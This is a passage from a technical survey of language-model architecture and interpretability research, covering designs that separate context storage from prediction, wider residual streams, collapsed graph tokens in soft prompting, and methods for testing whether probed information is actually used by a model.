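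In another variant, each prediction layer learned its own mixture of all the storage layers. The top layer supplied 35–64% of the mixture, the largest share in every case, but the later prediction layers took about a third from storage layers 1 to 9. The effect of removing layers varied more between runs. Without its top storage layer, Sequential's loss rose by 2.26 nats in one run and 0.56 in the other.

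### Letting every prediction layer read the finished storage

These results led Kim to the Sequential design, which finishes storing the context first and then makes it available to every prediction layer. A standard transformer cannot provide the same access because its upper states are already turning into predictions by the time later positions read them.

The table compares models with 92 million parameters, not counting the embedding and output tables. All use about the same amount of computation except Monea and colleagues' design, which needs 1.83 times as much:

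| Model | Loss | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.865 | 2 |
| Two-tower | 2.838 | 2 |
| One vector stores first, then predicts | 2.826 | 1 |
| Same, with the direct gradient cut | 2.846 | 1 |
| Sequential | 2.801 | 2 |
| Monea and colleagues' design | 2.797 | 2 |

The third row shows that much of the gain does not require a second vector. In that model, each vector passes through six storage layers and then six prediction layers. Later positions read only its value after the sixth layer, so the last six layers don't need to store context for them. This version beat the standard transformer by 0.039 nats, or about 60% of Sequential's advantage. Starting the prediction from a fresh vector added the other 0.025 nats.

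In the fourth row, Kim stopped the prediction gradient from flowing directly down the vector into the storage layers, so it could reach them only through attention. The loss rose by about 0.02 nats, whereas it should have fallen if this gradient mainly disrupted storage. The model apparently benefits when the lower layers also prepare the vector for prediction, but the evidence is tentative because it comes from a single run.

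More than half of Sequential's gain over Two-tower comes from tokens that appear for the first time in a document. About 19% of tokens complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text, but they account for only 8–14% of the gain, so better copying is not the main source of the improvement. Better access to the upper storage layers therefore seems to help prediction in general, not only the retrieval of exact tokens.

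Sequential can be worse than the standard transformer at long-range retrieval. Kim continued training models on texts of 32,000 tokens and tested whether they could find a five-digit number hidden in filler text. At that length, Sequential with six layers per tower found the number 15% of the time, compared with 28% for the standard transformer. At 4,000 tokens, Sequential was ahead by 91% to 73%.

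Sequential's advantage over the standard transformer also shrank at the largest size. Its loss was lower by 0.074, 0.079, 0.064 and 0.042 nats in models of 11.5, 27, 92 and 327 million parameters. At 327 million, Monea and colleagues' design had a loss 0.028 nats lower than Sequential after training on the same amount of text. When Sequential used the computation it saved to train on nearly twice as much text, its loss was 0.025 nats lower than that of their design. Kim did not tune the learning rate for each model, and many of the comparisons rest on one run, so these results do not show what happens at larger scales.

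### Making separation cheaper

Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, tried to keep the benefit without the cost. Their prediction vector provides no keys or values at all, so no other position ever reads it. The model can then compute storage and prediction in two fast passes. They tested the design on a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text:

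| Training | Loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8957 | 1.00 |
| Separated throughout | 2.8673 | 1.57 |
| Separated after 42.5% of training | 2.8691 | 1.33 |
| Separated after 75% of training | 2.8756 | 1.14 |

Switching to two vectors late in training still brought 94% of the gain in the third row and 71% in the fourth. Most of the benefit appeared within about 15 billion tokens of the switch. Training with one vector for both purposes therefore did not prevent the same weights from quickly learning to use two.

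The gap narrows when the standard model gets the same resources. With equal training time, separation was better by 0.005 to 0.013 nats, and the latest switch did best. With equal arithmetic operations, separation throughout training was 0.006 nats worse than standard training, but the two late switches were still 0.005 to 0.009 nats better. These differences are small for an experiment with one main run per setting.

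Sharing one feed-forward calculation between the two vectors at each position further reduces training time. Training with separation throughout then took 1.35 times as long as standard training instead of 1.57, but the loss was about 0.005 to 0.010 nats higher. In a small speed test of text generation, the extra vector added only about 1% to the time per token, because the hardware can process both vectors together.

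### Is room in the stream the bottleneck?

If storage and prediction conflict because they need the same directions in the residual stream, a wider stream should reduce the conflict even if both still share it. This is hard to test in a standard transformer because widening the stream also enlarges nearly every weight matrix.

Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, avoid this by replacing the vector at each position with a matrix M. To store a vector x, a layer adds the product wxᵀ, where w is a learned key. To read, it multiplies M by a key. Suppose M holds two vectors, x₁ and x₂, with keys w₁ and w₂ of length 1. Reading with w₁ gives

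w₁ᵀM = x₁ + (w₁ · w₂)x₂

If the keys are at right angles, the result is exactly x₁. If their cosine is 0.1, the result also includes a tenth of x₂. Adding rows to the matrix allows more keys at nearly right angles and requires only that the keys be longer.

Increasing the residual stream from 384 to 4,096 numbers lowered the loss with each increase, while the model's parameters and computation changed by less than 1%. The model with 4,096 numbers needed 25% fewer training tokens than the one with 768 to reach the same loss. With equally large streams, the matrix model and an ordinary transformer had almost the same loss, 3.42 and 3.43, so the larger stream seems to matter more than the matrix form. The tests covered models of up to 405 million parameters. In the largest comparison, each training step took 7.2 seconds instead of 4.1.

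Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*, found that extra width stops helping fairly soon. Their model carries a wide state between blocks of layers and projects it down to the ordinary width inside each block. Part of the gain came from normalising the state between blocks. With this normalisation, adding the projections without extra width helped little, but doubling the width clearly improved the model. Tripling or quadrupling the width added little more, roughly what the extra parameters alone would explain. In a larger model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, doubling the width lowered the training loss by 0.021 nats.

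The limit may come from how layers use the extra room. Hyper-connections, another way to widen the stream, keep several parallel copies of it and learn how to mix them. Each layer still produces a single output vector and adds scaled copies of it to all the streams. *xHC* (2026) argues that extra streams become increasingly redundant as a result. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets different groups of attention heads or feed-forward channels read different mixtures of the streams and write separate outputs. The paper reports that this overcomes the diminishing returns from adding streams and makes training 10% more efficient than an earlier version of hyper-connections.

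Some large models also use wider streams. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with 125 billion parameters and four parallel streams. Limiting each block to the two streams it used most had almost no effect on the loss at first, but became harmful with further training. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much of the extra room a model eventually uses.

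More room and separate vectors probably solve partly different problems. Double memory gave Monea and colleagues' model more stored vectors than separation did, yet separation predicted better. Widening might still relieve some of the conflict, as the second coordinate did in the simple example, but a lower loss would not be enough to show this, because extra room can help in other ways. Probing each layer of a wider model for the previous token would be more informative. If the token disappears from the last layers for lack of room, it should remain readable there in a wider stream, whereas extra width should make little difference if it disappears because no later position reads the top state.

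## Testing whether a collapsed representation still carries usable signal

Even if a probe can read the previous token from the last layers of a wider model, the model may not use it. When hidden states are nearly identical, the differences between them look too small to matter, but the model may still depend on them. In both cases, changing the vectors and observing the output can settle whether the model uses the information. But the results are easy to misread because many changes also disturb what all the vectors have in common.

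### A test procedure

Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, developed a set of such tests for vectors that describe graphs to a language model. A graph here is a network of entities and the relations between them. Let tᵢ be the vector for example i and μ the average over many examples, so that

tᵢ = μ + rᵢ

where rᵢ is the part specific to that example. In collapsed vectors, μ is long and rᵢ is short. The tests treat the two parts differently:

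1. Measure the average cosine between vectors and the length of rᵢ relative to μ.
2. Replace tᵢ with μ. If the answers get worse, the model probably benefited from rᵢ.
3. Replace tᵢ with tⱼ, the vector of another example. This keeps μ but adds the wrong specific part. If the output changes, the model responds to that part.
4. Replace tᵢ with zero. This removes both parts and mainly tests whether the model needs μ.
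5. Train the same system again with a learned constant in place of tᵢ. If it does equally well, it never needed the graph in the vector.
6. Run the unchanged model twice to see how much the results vary by themselves.

Steps 2 and 3 can disagree, because a wrong rⱼ may mislead a model that gains nothing from the right rᵢ.

### Graph tokens that are almost identical

The main test case is G-Retriever, a 2024 system that gives a language model the same graph twice, first as a single vector called the graph token and then as text listing entities and relations. To make the graph token, a graph neural network summarises the graph as a vector, and a small network called the projector maps this vector to the width of the model's word embeddings. Training adjusts the graph network and the projector but usually leaves the language model unchanged.

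Di Francesco and colleagues used three question sets. The questions in ExplaGraphs are about whether one argument supports or counters another, those in SceneGraphs are about the contents of a scene, and those in WebQSP are factual. Across nine combinations of dataset, graph network and language model, the average cosine similarity between graph tokens was 0.985 to 0.998. Before the projector, it was 0.42 to 0.69, so most of the similarity arose in that step.

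On WebQSP, rᵢ was 5.7% as long as μ. If the rᵢ of different examples are at right angles to μ and to each other, the cosine between two examples' graph tokens should be 1/(1 + 0.057²), or 0.997, close to the measured 0.996. But the graph tokens were about 29 times as long as an ordinary word embedding on WebQSP, so rᵢ was still about 1.7 times as long as a word embedding. The high cosine alone therefore does not show that the model ignored rᵢ.

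The table gives the accuracy of G-Retriever with Llama-2-7B, and the change in percentage points for each replacement:

| Graph token | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.56% | 81.35% | 70.33% |
| Mean over training examples | −0.18 | −0.35 | −1.84 |
| Another example's token | −1.26 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
| Token computed from another graph | −1.08 | −1.10 | −0.55 |
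| Zero | −81.95 | −70.05 | −59.64 |
| Constant trained without any graph | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.92 |

The third and fourth rows are almost the same test for G-Retriever, because its graph network does not take the question as input. They differ only in which other example supplies the graph.

The model got its information about the graph mainly from the text. Deleting the text lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points. Even without the text, replacing the graph token with the mean changed accuracy by no more than about one point.

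The constant in the last row passes through the same projector as the graph token. Its score shows that the system can get the same benefit without seeing a graph. A simpler baseline, a constant vector trained directly, scored 11 to 25 points below G-Retriever, so comparing against that baseline alone would make the graph token appear to contribute a great deal.

### Why zeroing costs so much more than swapping

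Swapping two graph tokens leaves μ in place, while zeroing them removes it. Training turned μ into a soft prompt, a learned vector that steers the unchanged language model towards the task.

On ExplaGraphs, accuracy with a zero token was 3.6%, but always giving the more common of the two answers would score 58.8%. The model had probably stopped answering in the required form. A large loss from zeroing therefore shows that the model needs some nonzero vector at that position, but not necessarily the one for the current graph.

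Shrinking the graph token to the length of a word embedding, without changing its direction, reduced accuracy by 65 to 82 points, about as much as zeroing it. Halving the length reduced accuracy by 4.5 to 8.1 points, and doubling it by 0.8 to 4.2.

The vector must keep roughly the length at which it was trained, but that length need not be large. On ExplaGraphs, a constant vector trained at word length also reached 85.56%, then lost 79 points when Di Francesco and colleagues doubled its length. An intervention that changes the length can therefore do great damage without removing any information about the input.

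### Small effects and random variation

On WebQSP, two runs with the same weights generated different text for 63% of the answers, and their accuracy differed by 1.04 points. The graph network adds numbers in an order that varies between runs, and the tiny rounding differences are enough to change the text.

A statistically significant drop in accuracy is not enough to show that a collapsed representation still carries usable signal. In one control, the tokens of different examples differed by only about 0.0003, yet swapping them lowered accuracy by 1.72 points with a p-value of 0.015. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore count an effect only if it exceeds two points and has a p-value below 0.05. This rule reduces false positives, but it can also exclude small real effects.

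The probability of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure. Repeating a run changed the average loss per answer token by only 0.0003 nats. Replacing the graph token with another example's raised the loss by 0.018 nats on WebQSP, 0.017 on SceneGraphs and 0.001 on ExplaGraphs. All three increases are below the preset threshold of 0.03 nats, so none counts as evidence of use. But the increases on WebQSP and SceneGraphs are nearly 60 times the difference between repeated runs, so the example-specific parts of the tokens did affect the output on those datasets, although the replacement made each answer token only about 1.8% less likely on average.

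In one case, a collapsed token seemed to matter more. With Qwen2.5-3B on ExplaGraphs, the graph tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but using another graph lowered accuracy by 4.51 points, which passes both thresholds. However, using another example's token, which is nearly the same test in this system, lowered accuracy by only 2.17 points, and that drop was not significant. The study also ran many tests without correcting for their number, so this exception is weak evidence.

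### Graph information that the model can ignore

To test what the tokens contained, Di Francesco and colleagues trained a linear map from each graph token to a sentence embedding of the graph's text. On new examples, they ranked all the candidate texts by how well they matched the result. They also built a version of the system that avoids collapse. It trains the graph network to separate examples before the language model is involved, keeps that network fixed, and adds a second vector for the soft prompt. The table compares the two versions:

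| Dataset and system | Average cosine | Median rank of the correct graph | Rank with a constant token | Accuracy change with another graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneGraphs, G-Retriever | 0.993 | 248 | 500 | −1.10 |
| SceneGraphs, new version | 0.133 | 427 | 500 | −5.30 |
| SceneGraphs, new version with Qwen | 0.139 | 450 | 500 | −6.50 |
| ExplaGraphs, G-Retriever | 0.997 | 139 | 139 | −1.08 |
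| ExplaGraphs, new version | 0.099 | 41 | 139 | −1.44 |

On SceneGraphs, the collapsed tokens held more readable information about the graph than the spread-out ones, but the model responded more to the spread-out ones. On ExplaGraphs, the new version made the graph much easier to read, yet substituting another graph had no clear effect on accuracy and changed the loss by only 0.003 nats. Removing the text did not make the model rely on the token.

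In the opposite case, where the model uses information that the probe barely detects, the probe's limits may be the cause. The probe is linear, and its target is a single sentence embedding, which cannot describe a whole graph in detail.

The model responded to the graph token, but its answers did not improve. On SceneGraphs, the new version with Llama-2-7B scored 72.50%, almost nine points below G-Retriever. Replacing the graph token with one from another graph raised the loss by 0.167 nats, but replacing it with the mean token lowered the loss by 0.029 nats. The model was therefore sensitive to a wrong graph but did not benefit from the right one.

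The new version's graph network also takes the question as input, so swapping the whole token can replace information about the question too. In a variant trained without entity names, using another example's token lowered accuracy on SceneGraphs by 9.60 points. Swapping the graph but keeping the original question changed accuracy by only +0.35 points. The first test alone would have suggested that the model was using the graph.

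Di Francesco and colleagues found similar collapse in three later systems, including some with many graph tokens per example. They tested these systems only on WebQSP and did not measure likelihoods, so they could have missed small effects like those in G-Retriever.

### From input vectors to hidden states

All these graph tokens are inputs to the language model. Applying the same procedure to the model's residual stream would extrapolate from these experiments and require some changes.

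Replacing a graph token at the input affects everything the model computes from it. Replacing a hidden state at layer 20 tests only what layer 20 and later computation still contribute, because other positions have already attended to that position in lower layers.

A hidden state combines the current token, its position and its context. Swapping hidden states between two random texts changes all three. A test of whether a state carries the previous token should therefore use two texts with the same current token at the same position but different previous tokens.

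The mean can also be a poor replacement if the states are not very similar. For many vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of c, the mean is √c times as long as each vector. It keeps 99.5% of the length when c = 0.99, but only 37% when c = 0.14. Much of the effect of the replacement could then come from the change in length. States with massive activations need a separate mean because they would dominate a shared one.

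The trained constant has no equivalent inside a language model that takes little compute, because the model would need training to work with a constant at that layer. It might also use other positions to make up for the missing information.

### Truncating the compressed layers

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, tested hidden states in the compressed part of a model by removing their weakest directions. The starting point is a "token covariance map", which is the Gram matrix of the centred states divided by the number of coordinates, D:

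C = H̃H̃ᵀ / D

Each row of H is one token's state, and H̃ is H after centring. Entry (i, j) of the map measures whether the states at positions i and j differ from the average in a similar way. The map therefore shows how parts of a prompt, such as the question and the answer options, vary together.

Eliasof calculated these maps for 14 models on 12 multiple-choice datasets. In 99.97% of cases, the effective rank was lowest between the first and last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rank was lowest at about 11% of the depth, but the correct answer was easiest to read at about 74%.

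A first-token state with a large norm could still cause part of this compression, and centring subtracts a fraction of that state from all the others. Eliasof also scaled the centred states to equal norm and found the compression in 91% of cases, but scaling before centring would be a better check.

For the intervention, Eliasof kept the top 25% or 50% of the map's eigenvectors, put them in a matrix U and replaced H with

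UUᵀH

The comparisons were random projections and Gaussian noise, scaled to change the states by the same total amount. The tests used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets, with 200 prompts for each pair of model and dataset.

Keeping only 25% of the eigenvectors at the most compressed layer lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. This drop does not prove that the weak directions carried information needed for the answer, because truncation hurt accuracy more than every comparison did in only 2 of 12 settings.

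Eliasof also measured the ratio of covariance between answer options to covariance within each option in the last layer. Around the compressed layers, truncation reduced this ratio more than the random projections did, but Gaussian noise reduced it slightly more than truncation. The damage could therefore come from the size of the change. But noise also disturbs the strong directions, so the weak ones may still matter.

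The formula has another problem, similar to the one with zeroing graph tokens. Centring makes the entries of each leading eigenvector of C sum to zero, so multiplying H by UUᵀ deletes the average state from every position, whatever share of the eigenvectors is kept. The comparisons match the size of this change but do not delete the average in the same way. Truncating H̃ and then adding the average back would test the weak directions more cleanly.

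### Transplanting one answer option

A second experiment by Eliasof gives better evidence that compressed states still carry usable content. It uses two versions of a multiple-choice prompt that differ only in one answer option, which has the same number of tokens in both. Eliasof used activation patching to insert the new option's states at one layer into the run on the original prompt, then compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the new option and to each original one as a continuation.

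At the most compressed layer, the transplant raised the new option's average log-probability per token by 3.7 nats relative to the best original option. The new option became the model's first choice in about 10% of cases (95% confidence interval: 3% to 18%).

The gain was 3.5 nats larger than with the states of an unrelated option and 3.7 nats larger than with noise of equal size. The compressed states must therefore differ in ways that depend on the text, and later layers must be able to use those differences. Similar effects appeared in neighbouring layers, so they are not unique to the point where effective rank is lowest.

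The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether the model compares the options. In two controls, which patched equally long spans elsewhere in the prompt, the advantage of the correct position was only 0.5 to 0.6 nats. The model may simply assign a higher probability to a text if it can copy that text from states anywhere in the prompt.

### Standardising before probing

A probe can fail because its training went badly, even if the information is easy to read. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found such a case when they compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model: an ordinary transformer and one with gated attention, which multiplies each coordinate of an attention head's output by a learned value between 0 and 1.

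The gate almost eliminates massive activations. The largest coordinate, averaged over layers and samples, was about 11,840 in the ordinary model and 87 in the gated one. Kim and colleagues (not the team behind *TULIP*) trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the next token. After one pass through the training data, the probes at layers 8 to 28 did much worse on the ordinary model than on the gated one, as if those layers of the ordinary model had lost the information.

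But some of these probes did worse than giving every token the same probability. A linear probe can match that score by setting all its weights to zero, so something had gone wrong in training. A weight's gradient is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies, so weights on a coordinate in the thousands get huge updates while weights on ordinary coordinates barely move.

Kim, Shin and Park then standardised the coordinates, as Timkey and van Schijndel did before measuring cosines. This does not give a linear probe any new abilities, because

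w · (h − μ)/σ + b = (w/σ) · h + b − (w/σ) · μ

where μ and σ hold the coordinates' means and standard deviations, and the divisions apply to each coordinate separately. Every probe on the standardised states has an equivalent on the original ones. Only the training becomes easier.

Most of the gap disappeared, but a smaller one remained in layers 8 to 17. Leaving out the first position eliminated this remaining gap, and training for up to five passes with smaller steps also largely closed it. The two models thus held similar amounts of linearly readable information about the next token, although gated attention produces outputs that fill more directions.

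The same check could show whether a few large coordinates explain the gap between Li and Subramani's linear and non-linear probes in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Features in bracket-sequence transformers

Artificial languages make it easier to test whether a model uses what a probe can read, because the correct rule is known. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")".

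They probed the last layer for the number of open brackets, or depth, and for the distance between brackets in the nested structure. The predictions for depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. For distance, the correlation was 0.35, so that information was only weakly readable. They then removed the directions the distance probe used, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random directions:

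| Directions removed, out of 64 | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |

Removing the depth directions also had little effect, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered performance by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

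When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' depth and distance directions from the queries and keys in the second layer, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They give no random comparison for this test, but it suggests that these directions help the model find the bracket. They therefore go too far in concluding that the models use attention to find the matching bracket but do not need these readable directions.

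Timing may explain the difference. The probes used the output of the last layer, after attention had already found the bracket. If the removal also happened there, it came too late to affect the search. The directions could still matter one step earlier, even if they are unnecessary in the last layer's output.

Sharma and colleagues do not report training new probes after removing the directions, so information about depth or distance may have remained in the state in another form.

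### Why removing one direction is not enough

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why a new probe is necessary. Suppose a state stores the same value y in both coordinates:

h = (y, y)

A hidden state (y, y) stores y in both coordinates, and a probe may read only the first. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second. Either way, y is still in the state, so the result does not show whether the model needs it.

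Jiang tested transformers, Mamba models and two kinds of recurrent network on artificial tasks. In a small Mamba model that had to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, a probe was 98.7% accurate. After Jiang removed that probe's direction, a new probe was 98.8% accurate. In 58 of 60 runs across all tasks and models, a new probe came within two percentage points of the original accuracy.

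A stronger test removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. It then compares the model's loss of accuracy with that from removing equally many random directions. The table shows the results for small transformers with 128 coordinates. A loss of 100% means that accuracy fell all the way to chance:

| Task and layer | Directions removed | Loss with probe directions | Loss with random directions |
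|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, last layer | 96 on average | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Combining permutations, last layer | 96 on average | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Bracket depth, first layer | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Bracket depth, first layer | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

Removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on the first two tasks. Based on that test alone, the models would have seemed to hardly use the information.

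The last row shows why the random comparison matters. Removing 100 of 128 directions does great damage whatever they contain, so the result for 32 directions is easier to interpret.

The last-layer results are less surprising than they look, because the probes predict the same labels as the model and only normalisation and the output head follow that layer. If no linear probe can recover the answer, the output head will usually fail too. The bracket result is more informative because three more layers follow the removal.

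In Pythia-160M, removing 256 of 768 directions lowered performance on the odd-or-even task by 71%, while removing random directions lowered it by 2.4%. But across the pretrained models, the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Wider models can hold many copies of the same information, and removing all of them may require deleting much of the state.

Even when the probes do reach chance, the model may still be able to use the signal. In one of the small Mamba runs, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate (chance was 50%) after 23 directions were removed, but the model still solved the task. Perhaps normalisation made the answer readable again, or the probe missed it.

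Jiang also points out a risk in removing directions found with standardised probes. Converting a probe back to the original coordinates divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, so the resulting direction can consist mostly of coordinates that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, one such direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it reduced performance by 0.02%, while removing the larger subspace reduced it by 89%. Standardising helps find information, but the resulting direction may be a poor choice for an intervention.

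### Choosing a test

The right test depends on whether the question concerns similarity, readability, the model's response or its need for the information:

| Test | Question answered | Control needed | False conclusion avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine and length of the specific part | How alike are the vectors? | The same measures before the suspected cause | Similar vectors contain no information |
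| Replacement with the mean | Does the model benefit from the specific part? | A repeated run and a mean of similar length | The model uses everything it responds to correctly |
| Swap with another example | Does the specific part affect the output? | A partner that differs only in the property of interest | A high cosine means the model ignores the difference |
| Zeroing | Does the model need any vector there? | The mean, and the same vector at other lengths | A large loss means the content was important |
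| Constant trained without the input | Does the system need that input? | The same projector and training | The input produced the benefit of a soft prompt |
| Truncation to the strongest directions | Do the weak directions matter? | Equally large random changes that treat the average state alike | Any damage means a loss of information |
| Transplant of states from another text | Can later layers use their content? | Unrelated states, noise and other positions | A low effective rank means the content is gone |
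| Linear probe on standardised states | Is the information easy to read? | Longer training and a test without the first position | A failed probe means missing information |
| Repeated removal with new probes | Does the model need what linear probes can read? | A fresh probe and equally many random directions | No effect from one direction means no use |
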